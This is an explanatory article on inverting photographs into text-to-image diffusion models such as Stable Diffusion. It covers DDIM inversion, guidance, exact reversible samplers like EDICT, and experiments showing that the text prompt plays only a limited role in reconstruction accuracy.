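# The text prompt's limited role in reconstructing an image by text-to-image diffusion inversion

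## How an image is inverted into a text-conditioned diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in a series of small steps, each guided by a written description called the prompt. Most research on this subject uses Stable Diffusion, which became public in 2022. Inversion means running such a model backwards, starting from an existing picture, usually a photograph, and computing the noise from which the model would generate it. Editing a photograph with these models requires some form of inversion, because the model can only rework a picture that it can first produce.

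Inversion usually takes a caption along with the photograph, but the caption often hardly affects how accurately the photograph is reconstructed. In one test in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, Mokady, Hertz and colleagues paired each of 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, with a caption drawn at random from the collection. Stable Diffusion still regenerated the photographs about as accurately as its image format allows. Their method also tunes a second input for each photograph, so the result may not hold for plain inversion alone. Even with the right caption, plain inversion often returns a visibly damaged picture once users turn the prompt's influence up to its normal working strength.

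### From pixels and words to a noise prediction

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. It runs diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, instead of on pixels. A separate pair of networks, together called the autoencoder, converts between the two. The encoder compresses a picture into a latent, and the decoder expands a latent into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a 512 × 512 colour picture, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions with 4 numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers. Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder first and intend it to discard only detail that people would not notice.

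A second network, the U-Net, does the actual generating, and it learns a rather modest task. Training takes the latent of a real picture, z₀, and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ sets how much of the picture remains at step t. It is close to 1 at the start, where the latent is nearly clean, and close to 0 at the end, where the latent is almost all noise. (Some papers write ᾱₜ for the same quantity.) The network is trained to predict the noise ε from the noisy latent zₜ, the step number t and the prompt, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. The prompt therefore influences the prediction only where it helps to predict the noise, and when the noise is light, the network can predict most of it from the picture that is still visible.

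A text encoder also turns the prompt into numbers, by splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converting them into a list of vectors, the text embedding, written C below. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their descriptions. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shuai, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million such pairs. The encoder pads short prompts so that the list always has 77 vectors. Even the empty prompt therefore has a full-size embedding, written ∅, which the network processes like any other embedding.

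Words reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here each image position has a query (a row of Q), each token has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), and d is the number of entries in a query. The layer compares the query at each position with the keys of all tokens, and the softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output at that position is the average of the tokens' values, weighted accordingly. If the query at the position where a cat's ear is forming is close to the key for "cat", most of the output there comes from the value for "cat". The weights for one token over all positions form that token's cross-attention map, which works like a heat map over the image. Because the weights at each position add up to 1, the tokens share the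 full weight even when none of them describes what is there.

The U-Net also has self-attention layers, in which queries, keys and values all come from the image. These layers carry information between parts of the image, and the text affects them only indirectly.

Newer models process text differently. SDXL, the larger successor to the 1.x and 2.x series, combines two text encoders and feeds the network a summary vector of the whole prompt in addition to using cross-attention, so its cross-attention maps no longer show all the ways text enters the network. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together. The formulas in the next part are for the older design.

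### One denoising step, forwards and backwards

To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network predicts. The original samplers added fresh random noise at each step, which makes the path impossible to retrace. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, described a sampler without that randomness, known as DDIM, which works with the same trained networks. Write ε(zₜ, t, C) for the network's prediction. A DDIM step first uses it to estimate the clean latent,

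ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε(zₜ, t, C)) / √αₜ

and then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next, slightly lower level:

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε(zₜ, t, C)

Everything here is deterministic, so the starting noise and the prompt together fix the final picture. Inversion wants the opposite direction, zₜ from zₜ₋₁, and rearranging the two lines gives it:

zₜ = √αₜ · (zₜ₋₁ − √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε(zₜ, t, C)) / √αₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε(zₜ, t, C)

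The latent zₜ appears on both sides of the equation, because the network needs zₜ as input to make the prediction used to compute zₜ. DDIM inversion avoids this problem by assuming that neighbouring latents are nearly alike and giving the network zₜ₋₁ instead. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (Huang, Huang et al., 2024) presents the exact and approximate versions side by side, which differ only in that input.

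An example with a one-number latent shows the size of the problem. Let √αₜ = 0.8 and √αₜ₋₁ = 0.96, which makes the matching noise factors 0.6 and 0.28. Suppose zₜ = 1 and the network predicts 0.5. The clean estimate is (1 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.875, and zₜ₋₁ = 0.96 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.98. Going back from zₜ₋₁ to zₜ with the same prediction returns exactly 1. If the network instead predicts 0.52 at zₜ₋₁, the result is about 1.007. The error is small, but the next backward step starts from this slightly wrong value, and a typical run has around fifty steps.

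Song and colleagues had reason to expect the errors to stay small, because they showed that the DDIM step resembles Euler's method for solving a differential equation. Euler's method follows a curve by taking short straight steps, and if the steps are short enough, it can follow the curve in either direction. This reasoning holds up for reconstructing the image but looks more doubtful for recovering the original noise. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) generated pictures of faces, bedrooms and churches from noise they had saved, then tried to recover that noise. The approximation was tolerable at high noise levels but poor in the first backward steps, near the clean picture, even with 1,000 steps. Existing inversion methods reconstructed the pictures reasonably well but consistently missed the true starting noise.

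These models worked directly on pixels and took no text input, so the figures may not transfer to Stable Diffusion. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the phrase "the noise behind this image". An ordinary photograph did not come from the model, so it has no true starting noise. Inversion produces a noise code, which is a starting point from which the model regenerates the photograph more or less well.

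### Guidance

In practice, a network that follows the prompt only as far as its training taught it to gives pictures that match the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with the empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

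The factor w is the guidance scale. At w = 0, only the empty-prompt prediction is used. At w = 1, the empty-prompt terms cancel and only the prompt's prediction is used. Above 1, the sampler goes past the prompt's prediction, in the direction away from the empty-prompt one. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, which gives 7.5 times the prompt prediction minus 6.5 times the empty-prompt prediction. This is a small difference between two large quantities, so errors grow.

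Papers number the guidance scale differently. Mokady and colleagues and both surveys of image editing use the convention above. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who introduced the technique, counted from the prompt prediction, so their 0 is w = 1 here and their 6.5 is w = 7.5. This difference also makes "without guidance" ambiguous. It normally means w = 1, with the prompt fully present, but a reader could take it to mean no prompt at all. Inversion and regeneration can also use different scales. Mokady and colleagues invert at w = 1 and regenerate at w = 7.5, so the two paths no longer match.

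### Measuring a reconstruction

Four terms recur in the experiments.

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two pictures pixel by pixel; for pixel values between 0 and 1 it is −10 × log₁₀ of the mean squared error, in decibels, and higher is better.
- LPIPS compares the two pictures' features inside a pretrained vision network, which tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixels do; it is a distance, so lower is better.
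- CLIP score is the similarity between a picture's embedding and a text's embedding in CLIP, and higher means a closer match between picture and text.
- The autoencoder ceiling is the accuracy left after encoding and decoding a picture with no diffusion in between.

Results from Song and colleagues illustrate the decibel scale. They inverted and regenerated 32 × 32 images with a model that had no text input and no autoencoder. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000, or roughly 18.5, 30.5 and 40 decibels.

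Stable Diffusion's autoencoder also limits how accurately an image can be reconstructed. Even when inversion recovers the latent exactly, the decoder returns a slightly altered photograph. Mokady and colleagues therefore treat the autoencoder's output as the upper bound, and "reconstructs perfectly" in this literature tends to mean "reaches that bound". They note that tuning the latent or the decoder to the individual picture could exceed the bound, but they chose not to do this.

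PSNR and LPIPS are computed without the prompt, so a photograph of a dining room reconstructed intact under a caption about surfing scores as well as one reconstructed under its own caption. CLIP score does measure agreement with the text, but it is not fully independent of Stable Diffusion 1.x, which uses CLIP's text encoder. When the aim is to edit, image-similarity scores can favour the less successful method. In a test on 1,000 images where the task was to replace the main object, Mokady and colleagues' method had a worse LPIPS than a rival, Text2LIVE (29.1 against 20.0), but a classifier recognised the requested new object more often in its results (61.1% against 47.5%). The object filled much of the frame in most of these images, so a method that changed little could keep a good similarity score while failing the task.

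### What "the model represents this concept" can mean

Whether a model represents cats because it can reconstruct a photograph of one depends on what is meant by "represents". One example is a photograph of a cat beside a mirror, inverted with the source prompt "a cat sitting next to a mirror".

The weakest claim about inverting a photograph of a cat by a mirror is that the image can be recovered, meaning that some noise code exists from which the model regenerates it. A stronger claim is that the model responds to the word in the prompt, so that its noise predictions or cross-attention maps differ between "cat" and "dog" in a way that depends on which word fits the photograph. The third claim is that the prompt controls the image, so that changing "cat" to "tiger" while keeping the noise code produces a tiger by the same mirror. Recovery guarantees neither response nor control. Control requires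 some response, since the picture cannot change unless the predictions do, but the predictions may shift without producing a tiger.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that part of a neural network represents a property of its input: its activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She wrote about language models, so applying the criteria to image generators extends her proposal.

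Recovery does badly by this standard. The noise code carries information about the cat only because it was computed from a picture of the cat, and a compressed file of the photograph carries that information too. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a permissive sense of "represent" in which any non-constant function of some data represents that data. The noise code represents the cat in that sense, but so does almost anything else computed from the photograph. Successful recovery also doesn't depend on getting the concept right. If the source prompt says "dog" and the cat is still reconstructed accurately, the PSNR is high.

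Comparing right and wrong words at least makes a mistake possible, because the model could respond to "dog" as though it were the right word. A prompt edit comes closer to Harding's second criterion, since it tests whether the word affects the output. But it is less precise than her method, which intervenes on the activations inside the network. Editing the prompt changes the input, so it doesn't show which component caused the effect.

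Harding's criteria for representation are relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes them less general, and its own account drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. The objection has some force against a general theory, but for inversion, relativity to a task seems more useful than harmful. Reconstructing a photograph and editing it are different tasks for the same network, and a word that has almost no effect on the reconstruction may determine the result of the edit.

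## Why the mathematics allows reconstruction under any prompt

DDIM inversion can recover a photograph under a false caption because the caption is only a fixed input to the network. It affects the noise predictions in the same way on the way from picture to noise and on the way back. If the predictions are smooth and the steps are infinitely small, the two effects cancel exactly, whether or not the caption fits the picture. Real samplers take finite steps, so the effects cancel only approximately.

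### Sampling as a differential equation

The DDIM step becomes simpler after a change of variables from the paper in which Song and colleagues introduced it. Let u = z / √α be the latent divided by the factor that multiplies the picture in it, and let σ = √(1 − α) / √α be the amount of noise relative to picture. A clean latent has σ = 0, and an almost purely noisy one has a large σ. The two lines of the DDIM step then reduce to one:

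uₜ₋₁ = uₜ + (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ) · ε(zₜ, t, C)

The change in u is the change in σ multiplied by the predicted noise. This is Euler's method for the differential equation

du/dσ = ε(z, σ, C)

where σ takes the place of the step number. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, starts from the same reading of DDIM when it develops faster samplers. As the steps shrink, the sampler's path approaches a true solution of this equation.

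The prompt C stays constant along the whole path. Suppose the predictions are smooth, meaning that moving the latent by any distance changes the prediction by at most L times that distance, for some fixed number L. Let d be the distance between two paths under the same prompt. Each path moves at the rate the network predicts, so d grows or shrinks at a rate of at most L × d. Between two noise levels that are Δ apart, d can therefore change by at most a factor of e^(LΔ). If d is zero at one noise level, it is zero at all of them, so only one path runs through any given point. This is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which also guarantees that the path exists.

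Inversion follows the only path through the photograph's latent, out to a high noise level. Regeneration starts from the end of that path. No other path passes through that point, so regeneration must retrace the same path back to the photograph. The proof is the same whether C is the right caption, a caption about surfing, the empty prompt or 77 random vectors. It also covers strong guidance, as long as w is the same in both directions, although L can then be much larger.

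Without the smoothness condition, the solution from a given starting point may not be unique. For example, the equation dx/ds = 2√x, starting from x = 0 at s = 0, has two solutions, x = s² and x = 0 for all s, so a path that ran back to zero could not be uniquely retraced. The operations inside Stable Diffusion's U-Net are smooth, so the condition should hold at least within any bounded region, but the theorem does not determine how large L is.

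The proof also requires the same prompt for inversion and reconstruction. Changing the prompt changes the differential equation, so the same noise code generally produces a different image.

### One image under three prompts

As a one-dimensional example, suppose an image is a single number. Prompt A describes images that follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Prompt B describes a normal distribution with mean −2 and the same standard deviation. The empty prompt describes an equal mix of the two. The image to invert is x = 2, so A is the right caption and B is the wrong one.

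For a normal distribution with centre m and spread s, the best possible noise prediction has a simple formula. After noising, u has centre m and variance s² + σ², of which σ² comes from the noise. The best guess therefore attributes the fraction σ² / (s² + σ²) of the distance u − m to noise, and dividing by σ gives

ε = σ · (u − m) / (s² + σ²)

With this prediction, the differential equation has the solution

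u − m = (x − m) · √(s² + σ²) / s

When u is converted back to the ordinary latent z and σ grows without limit, z approaches the noise code, (x − m) / s. Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, proved the corresponding formula for normal distributions in any number of dimensions. The code is the image's distance from the centre of what the prompt describes, m, divided by the spread, s. Under A it is (2 − 2) / 0.5 = 0, and under B it is (2 + 2) / 0.5 = 8. Regeneration reverses the formula, x = m + s × code, which gives 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 under A and −2 + 0.5 × 8 = 2 under B.

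The empty prompt needs another argument, because a mixture of two groups has no such formula. In one dimension, paths that cannot cross keep their order, so a point that starts to the left of another stays to its left. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that the points moved by the flow follow the distribution of the noised data at every noise level. The share of probability to the left of a path therefore never changes. Practically all of group B and half of group A lie to the left of x = 2, which makes 75% of the mixture. The noise code is therefore the point with 75% of a standard normal distribution to its left, or about 0.67.

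Each row of the table takes one of these codes and regenerates from it under all three prompts.

| Noise code of x = 2 | Result under A | Result under the empty prompt | Result under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inverted under A) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.67 (inverted under the empty prompt) | 2.34 | 2 | −1.66 |
| 8 (inverted under B) | 6 | 5.96 | 2 |

Each code returns the original image, 2, under the prompt used to produce it, but reconstruction fails when the prompts are swapped. Code 0 gives −2 under B, which is a typical image for that prompt but not the original. Code 8 gives exactly 2 under B, the wrong caption, but 6 under A, the correct one.

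The mismatch is nonetheless visible in the code. Generation normally starts from a standard normal draw, which exceeds 0.67 a quarter of the time and exceeds 8 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Inverting under B succeeds by finding a starting point that random sampling would almost never produce. The probability-flow paper by Song and colleagues also shows how to compute an image's likelihood from its code, by taking the code's probability density and correcting for how much the flow stretches or compresses space along the way. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) uses the same calculation, as do normalizing flows, an older family of generative models. In the example, the density of x = 2 is about 0.8 under A and about 10⁻¹⁴ under B.

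A mismatch would be harder to see in a real code. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers, and the sum of their squares in a random draw averages 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181. If a wrong prompt raised the average square by 5%, no single number would look odd, but the sum would be about 4.5 standard deviations too high. The code for a correct prompt may also be improbable, because inversion introduces its own errors.

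It is also uncertain how much of the example's geometry applies to pictures. Khrulkov and colleagues conjectured that the map from data to noise is nearly always close to the optimal transport map, which turns the data distribution into the noise distribution with the least total squared movement. In one dimension, that map is the quantile matching used above. Their numerical tests on random densities in two, three and seven dimensions supported the conjecture, although a published counterexample shows that it is not exactly true in general. For trained image models, they connect these distances with similarity in texture and colour. If they are right, the code reflects how a picture's pixels compare with those of other pictures, which may have little to do with concepts.

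### Finite steps and imperfect predictions

At a finite step size, DDIM inversion makes an error because it reuses the noise prediction from the neighbouring step. In *Negative-prompt Inversion*, Miyake, Iohara and colleagues (2023) expect this error to be small because the prediction changes continuously with the latent and the noise level.

In the example, a single step from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.6 under prompt B shows the error. At σ = 0.5, the exact path of x = 2 is 5.657 above B's centre, and the prediction there also happens to be 5.657. Inversion adds 0.1 × 5.657 and arrives 6.223 above the centre. The prediction at the new point is 6.121, so regeneration subtracts 0.612 and ends at 5.610 instead of 5.657. The round trip loses 0.8% of the distance from the centre. Two steps of 0.05 over the same range lose about 0.4%, so halving the step size halves the error.

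Under prompt A, the same steps lose nothing, because the loss is 0.8% of the image's distance from the prompt's centre, and the image is already at A's centre. A wrong prompt reduces accuracy here in proportion to how badly it fits, but the loss shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. Only measurements can show whether real captions behave like this.

In real networks, the error seems to shrink more slowly with step size than in the example. If the error were proportional to the step size, ten times as many steps would cut the squared error a hundredfold. In the test on small images by Song and colleagues, going from 10 steps to 100 cut it only about sixteenfold. The steps also cannot shrink indefinitely, because these networks typically train on a fixed list of 1,000 noise levels and not on the levels in between.

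The width of the distribution may explain why Zeng and colleagues found the approximation to be poorest in the first backward steps. In the formula for ε, the prediction is most sensitive to u when σ equals the spread s, where the slope is 1 / (2s). This slope is 1 for s = 0.5 but 50 for s = 0.01. Photographs probably contain many directions with very small spreads, because neighbouring pixels constrain each other tightly, and along those directions the prediction would change fastest at very low noise. *Schedule Your Edit* (2024) likewise describes the assumption of nearly equal predictions as failing from the start.

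*Dual-Schedule Inversion* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that DDIM inversion is mathematically irreversible. It says that exact recovery would require neighbouring latents to be identical, in which case no diffusion would take place. This is slightly too strong, because recovery would also be exact if the network returned the same prediction for two different neighbouring latents at every step, though that seems very unlikely for an ordinary photograph.

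Training also does nothing to make the network accurate far from the noised pictures it trains on. Under prompt B, the path of x = 2 stays eight spreads from the centre of the noised data at every noise level, where almost no training example would fall. The formula for ε still applies there, but a trained network may return a quite different value.

The image can still be recovered, because the uniqueness proof applies to any smooth predictions, good or bad. But the code of 8 in the example depends on the predictions being right, so a real network might well give a mismatched photograph an unremarkable code.

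### Removing the step error by algebra

*EDICT* (Exact Diffusion Inversion via Coupled Transformations; Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) reduces the reconstruction error by changing the sampler instead of using smaller steps. Every step of the new sampler has an exact inverse, whatever its size. The idea comes from normalizing flows, whose layers are invertible by design.

Any DDIM step has the form

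zₜ₋₁ = aₜ · zₜ + bₜ · ε(zₜ, t, C)

where aₜ = √(αₜ₋₁ / αₜ) and bₜ = √(1 − αₜ₋₁) − aₜ · √(1 − αₜ). If the prediction came from some other latent that was already known, instead of from zₜ itself, a subtraction and a division would be enough to recover zₜ. EDICT therefore runs two copies of the latent, z and y, and uses each to make the predictions for the other. One sampling step is

z′ = aₜ · zₜ + bₜ · ε(yₜ, t, C)

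y′ = aₜ · yₜ + bₜ · ε(z′, t, C)

zₜ₋₁ = p · z′ + (1 − p) · y′

yₜ₋₁ = p · y′ + (1 − p) · zₜ₋₁

The first two lines update the copies in turn, and the last two mix them slightly. Inversion undoes the four lines in reverse order:

y′ = (yₜ₋₁ − (1 − p) · zₜ₋₁) / p

z′ = (zₜ₋₁ − (1 − p) · y′) / p

yₜ = (y′ − bₜ · ε(z′, t, C)) / aₜ

zₜ = (z′ − bₜ · ε(yₜ, t, C)) / aₜ

Every input to the network on the right-hand side is already known when that line is computed, so inversion subtracts exactly the prediction that sampling added.

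The one-number step from the previous section provides a check. It has √αₜ = 0.8 and √αₜ₋₁ = 0.96, so aₜ = 1.2 and bₜ = −0.44. Suppose both copies start at 1, the network predicts half its input, and there is no mixing. Then z′ = 1.2 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.98 and y′ = 1.2 − 0.44 × 0.49 = 0.9844. When the step is undone, the network receives 0.98 and again predicts 0.49, so yₜ = (0.9844 + 0.2156) / 1.2 = 1. With yₜ known, zₜ = (0.98 + 0.22) / 1.2 = 1.

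Without mixing, the copies drift apart over fifty steps and the generated pictures become distorted. Each round of mixing multiplies the gap between the copies by p². Inversion reverses the mixing and so divides the gap by p², which makes rounding errors grow. Wallace and colleagues found values of p between 0.9 and 0.97 generally effective for fifty steps, and they typically use 0.93. At that value, the mixing alone enlarges a gap about 1,400 times over fifty inversion steps. This is harmless at double precision but could ruin the reconstruction at half precision, which Stable Diffusion normally uses, so they do all calculations in double precision.

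An exact inverse does not make EDICT a more accurate solver of the differential equation. *Rex* (2025), which develops other reversible samplers, cites a later proof that EDICT's error in a single step is proportional to the step size. Halving the step size therefore halves the error per step but doubles the number of steps, so smaller steps need not bring the path closer to the true solution. EDICT also calls the network twice per step, and *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) aims to reduce these calls while keeping the inverse exact.

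Exact methods also tend to store more than one noise code. In EDICT, both copies start as the encoded photograph and end as slightly different codes, and the guarantee of exact reconstruction applies to the pair. *Dual-Schedule Inversion* uses two interleaved lists of noise levels, such as 1, 21, 41, ..., 981 and 10, 30, 50, ..., 970. A step from 21 to 41 on the first list takes its prediction from the latent at 30 on the second, and the method also ends with a pair of codes.

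*ERDDCI* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first runs ordinary DDIM inversion, saving every latent along the way rather than only the final noise code, and then uses the saved latents as the network's inputs during regeneration. The derivation is correct, but some of these latents are almost clean pictures. A perfect reconstruction by this method therefore gives very little evidence about the final noise code.

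### Recovery without learning

Neither the uniqueness proof nor the EDICT algebra requires a trained network. EDICT requires only that the network return the same output whenever it receives the same input; the predictions need not be smooth. A network that always predicted zero noise would work. u would never change, the noise code would be the photograph's latent scaled down, and regeneration would scale it back up without loss, provided α never reaches exactly zero. A network with random weights would also reconstruct the cat by the mirror, up to rounding error.

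Training determines which code a picture receives. The probability-flow paper calls the encoding "uniquely identifiable", meaning that with enough data, capacity and optimisation, the code depends only on the picture and the distribution of the training data. With a prompt, that distribution would be the one for pictures with that caption. A network that had learned the separate distributions for prompts A and B would encode x = 2 as 0 under A and 8 under B, while one that had learned only their mixture and did not use the prompt would encode it as 0.67 under either. Both networks would reconstruct the image perfectly.

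Comparing the codes, or swapping the prompts between inversion and regeneration, would distinguish these two networks, but a difference would show only that the predictions depend on the prompt. A network that had learned nothing about cats could still shift every prediction by some arbitrary amount whenever the prompt contained the word "cat". Its codes would then differ, and reconstruction would fail when the prompts were swapped.

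## Reconstruction experiments with empty and mismatched prompts

Without extra guidance (w = 1), ordinary DDIM inversion seems to reconstruct a photograph slightly better with a fitting caption than with the empty prompt. In the cleanest comparison, the advantage is about one decibel, which is small compared with the other errors in inversion. Researchers have mostly compared the right caption with no caption and have rarely reported scores for deliberately wrong captions at w = 1, so the evidence on mismatched prompts is partly indirect.

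The introduction to *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes DDIM inversion at w = 1 as accurate with either the empty embedding or the source prompt. The paper presents this as common knowledge and doesn't measure it. In a comparison of five photographs, however, the researchers added a correction step for three because plain DDIM reconstruction left minor errors.

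### Captions against the empty prompt

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) quantified the comparison in *Uniform Attention Maps*. They inverted and regenerated the 700 images of the PIE image-editing benchmark with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 20 steps and no classifier-free guidance. Besides the caption and the empty prompt, they tested two changes to the cross-attention layers. One sets the layers' output to zero, and the other gives every token the same weight.

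| Condition | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 28.58 | 0.034 | 21.6 |
| Empty prompt | 22.88 | 0.124 | 69.6 |
| Caption | 23.89 | 0.101 | 55.4 |
| Cross-attention output set to zero | 24.36 | 0.103 | 51.2 |
| Equal weights, empty prompt | 26.97 | 0.057 | 29.0 |
| Equal weights, caption | 26.96 | 0.054 | 29.1 |

The caption improved the reconstruction by 1.0 dB over the empty prompt. The autoencoder alone accounts for 21.6 units of squared error. If autoencoder and inversion errors add up, which is only roughly true, inversion added about 48 units with the empty prompt and about 34 with the caption, so the caption removed about 30% of the inversion error. This effect is real and goes in the direction that the one-dimensional example predicts, where the error grows with the image's distance from what the prompt describes.

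In the row with zeroed cross-attention, the network received no text, yet the squared error was lower than with the caption and LPIPS was about the same. This suggests that the caption doesn't help by providing information about the picture. If reconstruction needed that information, removing it should have made the results worse.

Mo and colleagues also ran TF-ICON, an earlier method that replaces the meaningful caption with a special prompt built on a selected token. It reached 25.57 dB, 1.7 dB more than the correct caption. This is probably the closest thing to a test of a mismatched prompt at w = 1. But the special prompt was chosen for its stability, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary false caption, such as "two dogs playing" for a picture of a cabin, would perform.

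### Removing word-specific attention

Mo and colleagues trace much of the error to how cross-attention reacts to small differences in the latent. Because DDIM inversion uses the neighbouring latent, the queries differ slightly and the attention weights shift. Suppose the weight on "avocado" at one position is 0.70 during regeneration but 0.66 during inversion. The layer then adds slightly different content in the two directions, and the predictions no longer cancel.

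The remedy is to fix every weight at 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, so that the layer's output is the plain average of the tokens' values. Neither the values nor the weights then depend on the latent or the step number, so the output is identical at every position, at every step and in both directions. Text still enters the network, but every word has the same weight in every part of the picture.

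With this change, the squared error that inversion adds fell by about 85% for the empty prompt. The choice of prompt also had almost no effect. Swapping the caption for the empty prompt raised the squared error by 14 units under normal attention, but changed it by less than 0.1 under equal weights.

The content of the caption may still have some influence. Most of the 77 vectors for a short caption are padding, so the averages for a caption and for the empty prompt may be similar to begin with. Consistency between the two directions can't be the whole explanation either, because zeroed cross-attention is just as consistent and gained far less. Mo and colleagues suggest that zeroing disrupts the network because its other layers learned to work with some cross-attention output. That is plausible, though the network never trained with equal weights either.

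They also report that, across the 700 images, the error in the predicted clean image was larger when the cross-attention output differed more between inversion and reconstruction. I would expect this correlation whatever caused the error, since a latent that has drifted for any reason will produce different attention. The equal-weights result is better evidence because they changed the attention directly and measured the effect on the reconstruction.

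### Failures at w = 1 and the case for detailed captions

*FEC* (Chen and Huang, 2023) reports that some images are hard to reconstruct even at w = 1 or below. Chen and Huang tested Stable Diffusion with 50 steps on 143 image-prompt pairs, some with empty prompts. At w = 1, plain DDIM inversion averaged 21.9 dB, while the autoencoder alone gave 26.3 dB.

They also measured the squared error between the original latent and the regenerated one, and accepted values below 0.01. For negative-prompt inversion, which they regard as equivalent to setting w = 1, the average was 0.057, so the failures involve more than a few decibels lost in the decoder. It is harder to tell how common the failures are, because a few very bad cases could raise the average a good deal, and some pictures in the collection have complex backgrounds or low resolution, which make distortion more likely.

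In the same paper, pairs with an empty prompt averaged 20.9 dB and pairs with a real prompt only 15.5 dB. This difference is mostly due to guidance, because the averages appear to pool results at w = 1, 5 and 7.5. Changing w greatly affects the results with a real prompt but has no effect with an empty source prompt, where the two predictions in the guidance formula are the same. At w = 1, the average for the whole collection was about 1 dB above the empty-prompt figure. That agrees with the advantage that Mo and colleagues found for captions, although the pairs with and without a prompt may not contain the same photographs.

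Chen and Huang found another source of error, unrelated to the prompt's meaning. Stable Diffusion returned slightly different outputs for the same input when they ran it alone and when they ran two copies together. The difference in a single call was only a little over 10⁻⁵, but it could become visible after tens or hundreds of steps. The proof that inversion retraces its path assumes that the network gives the same output for the same input, which isn't quite true in ordinary software.

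Ravi, Kelkar and colleagues (2023) write in *PRedItOR* that more detailed and precise prompts give better inversions, and credit the observation to Mokady and colleagues and to Wallace and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues' main reconstruction experiment doesn't test this claim, since it used only the first listed caption for each picture and never compared a short caption with a long one.

*PRedItOR* demonstrates reconstruction on three pictures: a basket of apples, an oil painting of a building and a dog on a beach. Ravi and colleagues inverted them with Stable Diffusion 1.3 at a guidance scale of 1 but regenerated them at 5, so any damage could come from the guidance instead of the wording. For the dog, they also tried longer descriptions that mentioned its red collar or its gaze towards the camera. They show only the best result and list it with the short caption, "A white and brown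 dog sitting on the beach", so the extra detail doesn't seem to have helped with that picture.

Their main comparison was with a different model, which takes a CLIP embedding of the picture instead of text. It reconstructed the three pictures better. This fits the idea that a more precise condition improves inversion, but they had trained this model separately on 77 million images, so the condition was not the only difference. Even this model did not reconstruct the pictures accurately after a full inversion, but it did when they stopped the inversion 70% of the way through, when the latent still contains more of the original picture.

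*Tight Inversion* (2025) develops the same idea for text-to-image models. It argues that a condition closely matched to the picture improves both reconstruction and editing, and it uses the picture itself as the condition. This is consistent with the finding that empty prompts usually work, because a picture's embedding can specify colours, textures and layout that ordinary captions leave out. Using the picture may therefore help much more than replacing a wrong caption with the right one.

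### Whether step error explains the disagreement

The use of finite steps could explain the evidence on both sides. As the step size approaches zero, every prompt allows perfect reconstruction, so prompts should differ only in how fast the error shrinks. If so, taking more steps should reduce both the error under a fixed prompt and the gap between prompts, and a sampler with an exact inverse should show no gap.

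Wallace and colleagues tested part of this on the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured squared error on pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes the errors four times as large as they would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The autoencoder alone gave an error of 0.0153.

| Steps | DDIM with the empty prompt | Error above the autoencoder's | Ratio to the autoencoder's error |
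|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0301 | 0.0148 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 0.0234 | 0.0081 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.0190 | 0.0037 | 1.24 |

The error under the empty prompt falls towards the autoencoder's error as the steps get smaller, but slowly. With twenty times as many steps, the part above the autoencoder's error fell only fourfold, whereas an error proportional to the step size would have given a four-hundredfold drop. Smaller steps therefore help, but the fifty steps that people normally use are far from the limit in the proof. In the 20-step test by Mo and colleagues, the empty prompt left 3.2 times the autoencoder's error. That test used different pictures, so the figures don't form one curve, but its result is consistent with the same trend.

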